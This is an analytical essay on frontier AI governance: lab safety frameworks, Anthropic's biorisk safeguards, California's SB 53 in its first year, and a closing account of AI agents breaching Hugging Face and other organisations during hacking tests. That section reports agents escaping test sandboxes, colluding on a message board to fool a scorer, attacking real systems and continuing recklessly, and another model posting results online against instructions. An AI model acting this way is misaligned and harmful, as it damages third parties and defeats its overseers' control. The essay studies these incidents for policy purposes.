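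Each of these decisions has a reasonable defence, and outsiders can question them only because Anthropic published the details. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether such tests capture the real danger. Anthropic itself describes written planning trials as much weaker than real-world evidence, since they leave out laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial of this kind for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, though the other six may have run trials they didn't publish.

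### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic says the classifiers use a moderate amount of extra computing power. They also sometimes block legitimate questions, and vetted organisations can get exemptions. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including a rule that two people must approve access to it and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store it.

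Anthropic tried to limit the disruption to customers. "We really don't want to impact customers", its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said the classifiers target weapons that could cause a pandemic rather than every biological weapon that could kill.

In a public trial of an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the system in use may be less robust, partly because it is smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate questions. So the company accepted some drawbacks of using classifiers, but it also gave up some protection to limit them.

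Anthropic also interpreted its own rule. The policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which Anthropic took to mean that it must significantly obstruct the most likely routes to a weapon. In its report, Anthropic acknowledges stricter readings, such as that safeguards must cover every route or work every time, but rejects them because the burden would outweigh the benefit. Anthropic's reading is probably right, since no safeguard works every time. But a company with worse motives could use the same freedom to interpret a rule as requiring very little.

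### Whether agreeing the consequence in advance made the difference

The argument for the rule is that it shifted the burden of proof. OpenAI's managers would launch unless somebody could show a serious problem, which a tester with only a feeling that something was off couldn't do. An Anthropic tester who felt unsure about Opus 4 only had to say so, because the policy required the safeguards if a doubt remained unresolved.

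The timing complicates this argument. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 had stayed below the threshold but had outperformed earlier models on some tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4's results therefore supported a decision that Anthropic had mostly made already.

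The rule probably still mattered, because it gave Anthropic a reason to prepare. Without safeguards ready, the company might have had to delay its best model and lose customers, which is why it argues that the policy creates an incentive to build them in time. The GPT-4o testers raised their doubts shortly before launch, when the only remedy was to hold back the update. A company that can anticipate a threshold has months to find a cheaper remedy than delaying a launch.

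The two decisions differed in other ways. A pandemic is much worse than a sycophantic chatbot, so Anthropic's managers might have added safeguards even without a rule. Anthropic had numerical results, while OpenAI's testers mainly had impressions. Anthropic's remedy inconvenienced few customers, but OpenAI would have had to give up a version users preferred. Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive.

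A comparison within OpenAI avoids some of these problems. In April 2025, the company's rules didn't allow a behavioural fault to block a launch, and it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. After changing that rule, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of faults in the model's behaviour. The type of fault and the people who found it were broadly similar in both cases, but the outcome was the opposite. This is perhaps the best evidence that agreeing on a consequence in advance helps. But by then OpenAI was also dealing with lawsuits, the attorneys general and the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, and any of these could have made managers more cautious.

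Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 suggests that a company can act on a result without such a rule. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The misuse rules that had governed Opus 4 focused on weapons of mass destruction rather than hacking, so the restricted release looks more like a judgement about a particular model than the application of a threshold. Anthropic lost two months of wider sales but gained publicity and grateful customers among the organisations it chose.

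### Rules that companies can rewrite

The firmness of a consequence agreed in advance depends on the document that contains it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less in practice.

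Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, which allowed a comparison of old and new versions:

- **xAI**'s February 2025 version committed it to outside testing of its safeguards. The August version dropped the commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.
- **Google DeepMind** had set one threshold at a model that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version removed the figure and the dates. It also no longer named the internal councils that review risk.

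Neither company clearly justified these changes, although some may reflect lessons about what works. The changes will make it harder for outsiders and employees to tell when a company has crossed its own threshold. If a model made research 2.3 times faster, staff could have pointed to the old Google DeepMind text, but under the new text they would have to argue about what "substantially" means.

Anthropic made a larger change and explained it at length. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did, and version 3 removed that commitment. The earlier versions already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, reasoning that its model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government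 to act.

Other companies have similar clauses. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model that matched a rival's might not count. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Each company's reasoning can be sound while the combined result is bad. Suppose five companies all filter questions about pathogens, and one drops its filter. A second company can now truthfully say that removing its own filter would add little danger, because anyone with bad intentions could already use the first company's model. The remaining three can say the same with even more justification. Stelling and colleagues also note the opposite worry, raised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind less careful rivals without making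 anyone safer. If the public is equally exposed either way, a careful company's sacrifice achieves little, which is an argument for applying the same rules to every company by law.

Developers also judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. When Anthropic released Opus 4, Perrigo pointed out that no outside body decided whether the company was following its policy, and that the only external penalty for breaking it was a damaged reputation. California's law has since changed part of that. Developers also choose which version of a model to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. Google's published tests for dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Those tests show how often the model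 refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trial, and OpenAI reported detailed results for o1 both with and without them.

Developers are also voluntarily publishing less. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that major developers' average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop is partly because the researchers changed their questions and added some secretive companies, but scores also fell for most of the companies they had scored before, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed.

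Anthropic's most recent threshold decision concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2025) had judged Opus 4 to be below an earlier version of this threshold, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed its assessment of the risk that the model would act against its makers' wishes. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. As with Opus 4, it did not wait for proof. But by then its policy no longer committed it to pause alone, so employees who learned of the decision could not point to a rule requiring development to stop. The statement was also made to investors, who can sue over misleading filings, which gives a company a reason to be candid with them that it doesn't have with its own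 staff.

### What companies promise to tell employees

The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed made modest promises to staff. Anthropic committed to sharing summaries of its evaluations with employees, while OpenAI's employees could ask for summaries of test results. Stelling and colleagues mention employees at only these two companies when they describe who receives results.

Sending employees a summary could inform many more of them than supplying one on request. In Grossman's version of the hidden-payoff game, far fewer choosers stayed ignorant when the information appeared by default than when they had to click for it. An emailed summary is somewhere in between, because an employee can leave it unread. Asking for a summary also takes more nerve than clicking a button, since whoever handles the request will know who was worried.

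Anthropic's current policy gives staff the Risk Reports themselves rather than summaries. The revision that made this change also removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, so employees can now criticise a decision in more detail but have a weaker rule to appeal to.

Neither company's promise would have changed the GPT-4o launch. The testers who had doubts didn't need a summary of the test results. Anyone else at OpenAI who had asked for one would have learned that the update did well, because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

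## California's frontier AI law in its first year

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report what their assessments find. Before then, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond its reputation, but California can now fine it.

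SB 53 is milder than some legislators wanted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their models' risks, add reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In its analysis of SB 53, the committee called the new law's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

### Duties and deadlines

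SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. GPT-4o's flattery would fall outside the definition, however many people it harmed, because the harm happened in many separate conversations.

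| What a large developer owes | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | review every year, publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | the public |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model | by the day of release | the public |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
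| A report of each critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | the same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, responds to test results, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The developer decides what the framework says on each point, but must then comply with it. The report on a new model must summarise the developer's assessments under its framework, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

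The law counts an incident as critical if people are hurt because someone stole or tampered with a model, if people are hurt because of a loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk comes true. It also counts an incident as critical if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The first three require that harm has already happened, so incident reports are a poor way for the state to learn about a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

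SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Anthropic was reportedly earning nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), so the maximum fine is about half an hour of its revenue. Smaller companies that train big enough models must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't, because its penalty clause names only large developers.

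The public can't obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but it doesn't have to publish one on the summaries, so outsiders may never learn even how many contained unfavourable findings.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to run specific tests or put a minimum effort into testing. It also doesn't require an outside audit or ban the release of a model that fails a test. But a developer can become legally bound by a ban it imposes on itself. In the framework it wrote for the law, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless extra safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI also decides what is acceptable, so the commitment would bind it mainly when its own staff had already concluded that the risk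 was too high.

### "Any assessment"

The clause on internal use requires "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk. Whether "any" means "every" or "whichever exist", the clause doesn't require a company to carry out an assessment, and a company that hasn't done one has nothing to summarise.

Other parts of the law limit how far a company can exploit this. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A developer that promised monthly tests and ran none would be breaking its own framework, but it could have promised less testing in the first place.

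Suppose one developer writes in its framework that, before staff use a new model, testers will spend six weeks trying to get it to switch off the company's monitoring. The model does so in three of 50 attempts, and the developer includes this result in the summary it sends to the state. A second developer writes that it will assess internal risks "as appropriate". One of its engineers spends an afternoon on the question and finds nothing, and the developer sends the state a short, truthful and reassuring summary. Both developers have complied with the law, but the second appears safer even though it did very little testing.

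If the first developer later wants to test like the second, it has to publish the change with a justification. This requirement makes cutting back more awkward than it was before the law, and is probably SB 53's best protection against reduced testing. It does nothing about a framework that was vague from the start. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, internally used models are covered only "in some cases", and risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life.

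The two reporting duties also differ in scope. The public report covers only assessments that the developer made under its framework, whereas the confidential summaries have no such limit. If a worried employee studies on her own initiative whether an internal model could sabotage the company's security, her findings belong in the summary for the state. Cautious lawyers might therefore discourage such research.

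This resembles Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which firms must publish what they learn but may choose whether to learn it. There is no public evidence that a developer has tested less because of SB 53. The nearest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. The pressure came from a threshold that could have forced the company to slow down, and a disclosure duty is a much lighter burden. But SB 53 makes such thresholds legally binding if a company puts them in its framework, which gives the company a reason to judge that a model is below the threshold or to leave the threshold out.

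### No duty to tell staff

SB 53 does not require developers to share test results with their own employees. A developer's framework must cover how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The people who make that decision should therefore see the assessments, but the developer chooses who those people are.

The other relevant clause moves information in the opposite direction. It requires a company to give employees responsible for managing these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and to share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. This helps employees who already know of a danger, but not an engineer who has never seen the test results.

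Employees can read the public report on a new model, but the company may not publish it until launch day, after it has decided to release the model. If a company only uses a model internally, the state may know more about its risks than most of the employees who work with it.

### A disputed rule and a missing test

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, because it passed all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released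 the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had been monitoring internal use of its coding agents for five months. But the monitoring didn't run in real time, so it couldn't prevent harm well enough to meet OpenAI's own standard for internal deployment. The company added that it had "recently realized" its rule was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

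OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgement. It still concluded that the model wasn't autonomous enough to need the other safeguards. By contrast, it added safeguards against misuse by customers because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability.

The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours of work. This doesn't show that the model would sabotage anything, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that it was unlikely to try. But the lack of a good test made the release easier to justify.

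Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether its note explained the old rule or changed it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to comply with the existing version until it does. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

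The dispute does show a benefit of making companies publish. Without the system card, outsiders couldn't have known that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its own standard. OpenAI published system cards before SB 53 existed, so the disclosure can't be credited to the law, but the law gave the Midas Project a legal argument as well as a moral one.

### Tiers that never appeared

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its official framework under SB 53. It covers the risks of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, which it treats as still exploratory. For loss of control, a tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but less well than an expert, and it deceives people only when heavily prompted. A tier 2 model roughly matches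 an expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

The Midas Project checked whether OpenAI had applied these tiers and found none in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The cards also had no sections matching the four categories. The group counted at least three violations, for which OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each counts once.

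OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. That answer is reasonably good on hacking. The older framework defines a High capability in almost the same words as the newer one's tier 2. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, which closely resembles tier 3, so a reader could work out the missing tier.

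This answer is a poor one for loss of control because the older framework has no such category, as the Midas Project pointed out. OpenAI did publish alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, which was much less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions or get around controls in simulated workplaces. But those results measure how the model tends to behave, while the tiers mostly concern its capabilities, including whether it could hide from its monitors if it tried.

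OpenAI's framework gives it some room, since it promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But OpenAI also writes there, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for every category before accepting a risk. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments. If OpenAI made the assessment, a summary seems to be missing, unless the alignment results count as one. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, much as job applicants in New York can't tell why an employer has posted no audit.

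Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules as long as they follow them. That makes the missing tiers rather odd, since OpenAI wrote the categories itself only a few months earlier and filling them in would have cost very little compared with building a model. The omission could be due to neglect, a disagreement between lawyers and testers, or reluctance to put a number on a sensitive danger.

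The state has not publicly taken up either allegation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November. Press reports, such as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), described claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices rather than a failure to follow a framework or publish a result. As of early December, Bonta does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

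### What developers did differently

The law's clearest effect has been on developers' documents. OpenAI wrote a new framework that named two dangers its older one didn't treat as categories, loss of control and manipulation. But the company did not then publish a loss-of-control rating for each model, which would have made the change a real gain.

Anthropic's response was less encouraging. It had endorsed SB 53, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was already the most detailed in the industry. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with it, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic can therefore break its detailed policy without a fine, because the state can enforce only the thinner framework. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter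 rules, and a company has sensible reasons to keep ambitious promises out of a document that could lead to lawsuits. But a sceptic would also predict this response, since a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

Google's case concerned when a developer must publish a new report. In February 2026 it released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to running new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, that the older model's evaluations applied, and that Google had also run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign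 that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, the public report was seven days late. SB 53 leaves each developer to define in its framework when a change is large enough to require a new report, so Google could still dispute that the report was late.

The law would at least give the state something to enforce in a case like xAI's. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time. The lower rate might reflect a safer model or only training aimed at the test.

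None of these changes was to a model. No developer has publicly credited SB 53 with a delay, a new safeguard or a cancelled release. The large changes at OpenAI in the second half of 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach, which would have alarmed the company with or without the law. Some effects could be hidden, because a developer that fixed a problem before describing it to the state would have no reason to announce it. A year is also a short time in which to measure a law's effects, and researchers needed several years of data to do so for the laws on mines and drug trials.

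### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Gallagher criticizes both laws for letting companies choose the content and check their own compliance. A developer that operates nationally has much the same basic duty in all three states, which may increase the consequences of breaking a promise without making the promise more demanding.

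The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing than California's law. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code also expects them to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A developer covered by these rules can't truthfully report that it has nothing to disclose because it never tested its model, but it still has considerable control over how thorough the tests are.

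The European rules also still apply after a model's release. In its framework, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model covered by the Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and to consider an update for its most capable models every six months. SB 53 requires a new public report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

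OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to telling staff any more under the European code than under California's law. For the code, OpenAI gives oversight of these risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and it doesn't promise to show test results to ordinary employees. Anthropic does promise to share its Risk Reports with staff, but it makes that promise in its voluntary policy, not in the one it wrote for California.

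### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of SB 53 mostly don't claim that disclosure alone will make models safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that governments may fix the wrong rules in place if they write detailed ones too early, but that harm may come first if they wait for certainty. A disclosure law lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions while the government gathers evidence and checks their claims, so later rules can rest on better information. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards.

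This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, and the alternative in 2025 was probably no law at all, since Newsom had already vetoed a stricter one. Its weak point is that if developers choose their own tests, officials who used the summaries to write rules would start from a biased sample. There has also been little checking so far. SB 53 allows the attorney general to sue, but it doesn't require any agency to repeat a developer's tests.

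Gallagher argues that the law is too weak because it sets few minimum standards, nobody independent checks that companies follow their frameworks, and nothing stops a company from weakening its framework. She argues that audits alone wouldn't help, because a company with an undemanding framework would pass. She prefers the model of American accounting, where an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. That model is a better guide to who should write AI standards than to what the standards should contain, since AI evaluators don't yet agree on what to measure.

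The first year gives both sides some support. Published documents let a small nonprofit find apparent breaches within days or weeks, the kind of evidence supporters hoped for. But cyberattacks by AI agents during testing changed the politics. The companies disclosed these attacks themselves, and SB 53 probably did not require them to report the best-known one.

### Stronger rules or none

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, a year after lobbying against it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another company's security. It also asked for stronger protection against models that bypass internal controls. Compulsory monitoring would partly fix the problem with "any assessment", since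 a developer couldn't avoid a bad result by choosing not to watch. But it wouldn't require developers to run biological-weapons tests or show the results to staff.

OpenAI had a commercial motive too. It had just paid for similar safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would make its rivals pay for them as well. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said that the rules could protect established companies from smaller ones if they applied more widely, but that they might also be necessary. Companies that have already paid for a safeguard may help regulators require it, but they may be less helpful in identifying which other safeguards are missing.

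In September Newsom signed two laws that create a register of AI auditors and a scheme to certify independent ones. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. This weakens the usual legal advice to avoid creating records, because an audit record can help a company in court.

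On 18 November a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards in place of the companies' own and that independent testers assess models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers rather than letting them choose and hire their own.

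If legislators adopted all these proposals, California would require firms to test as well as disclose, the combination that makes them find and repair faults in the middle row of the worked example. The state still wouldn't guarantee that employees see the results, since none of the recommendations CalMatters lists mentions this. Legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

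Congress may override SB 53 before California can strengthen it. In March 2026 the White House called on Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A later draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws and also create federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the override could take effect long before the federal rules work, because they depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Developers would then temporarily have neither state nor federal duties. SB 53 itself provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

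## The Hugging Face breach and the search of old test logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, and within about two weeks Anthropic and Meta had both said that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests. Anthropic found its cases in the records of tests it had run weeks or months earlier. It could not have reported them sooner because nobody had read those records.

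### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

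Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had met on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to beat.

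Staff had several warnings, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp that the board existed |
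| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | Advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal software server, which had crashed | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
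| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test, made the connection to Hugging Face and announced it |

The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. By then, somebody at OpenAI had known for six weeks that agents were getting out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the people who restarted the tests on 7 July believed they had fixed the problem. If the team that noticed the agents in May had told everyone who ran or guarded these tests, the July responders would at least have known what to look for. This is the best case so far for a duty to tell staff, because people in the company already had the information the responders lacked.

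The alert on 27 June gives weaker support for disclosure. The responders that day had identified the message board but let the test continue. They may have thought that agents attacking things was normal in a hacking test. More disclosure would not have helped them, because they already had the information and underestimated its importance.

OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had looked at. After the breach, it reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had risen while it was training one of the models involved. In some cases the training had rewarded the cheating. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too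 optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what they had missed.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators couldn't check who knew what, because OpenAI limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents. Still, companies rarely invent warnings they failed to act on, so the embarrassing parts of the timeline are fairly credible.

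Earlier in the year, OpenAI had responded better to a clearer warning. Staff had told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but it got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI recorded the misbehaviour, withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then brought it back. Nobody had forced it to do so. But OpenAI did not tell the public until at least ten weeks later, the day before it announced the Hugging Face breach. Until then, other developers had no reason to ask whether their own models had done the same.

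### Anthropic reads its old records

Anthropic started searching its old test logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and had found three intrusions by the second. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

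An outside testing firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In six runs, the earliest in April, models attacked the real systems of three organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed any of this, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

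The intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At ten minutes per run, one person would need nearly 12 years of working time to review them all, so it isn't surprising that no employee had found the intrusions by chance. The search took about a day with AI agents doing most of the reading, so Anthropic could presumably have run it in May or June. The company acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking the internet connection before the tests would have helped.

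The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs the search had skipped, because it was collecting records for METR, an outside organization, to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found no other case as serious.

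Finding a record is also easier than interpreting it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by its second report. Researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that its targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words.

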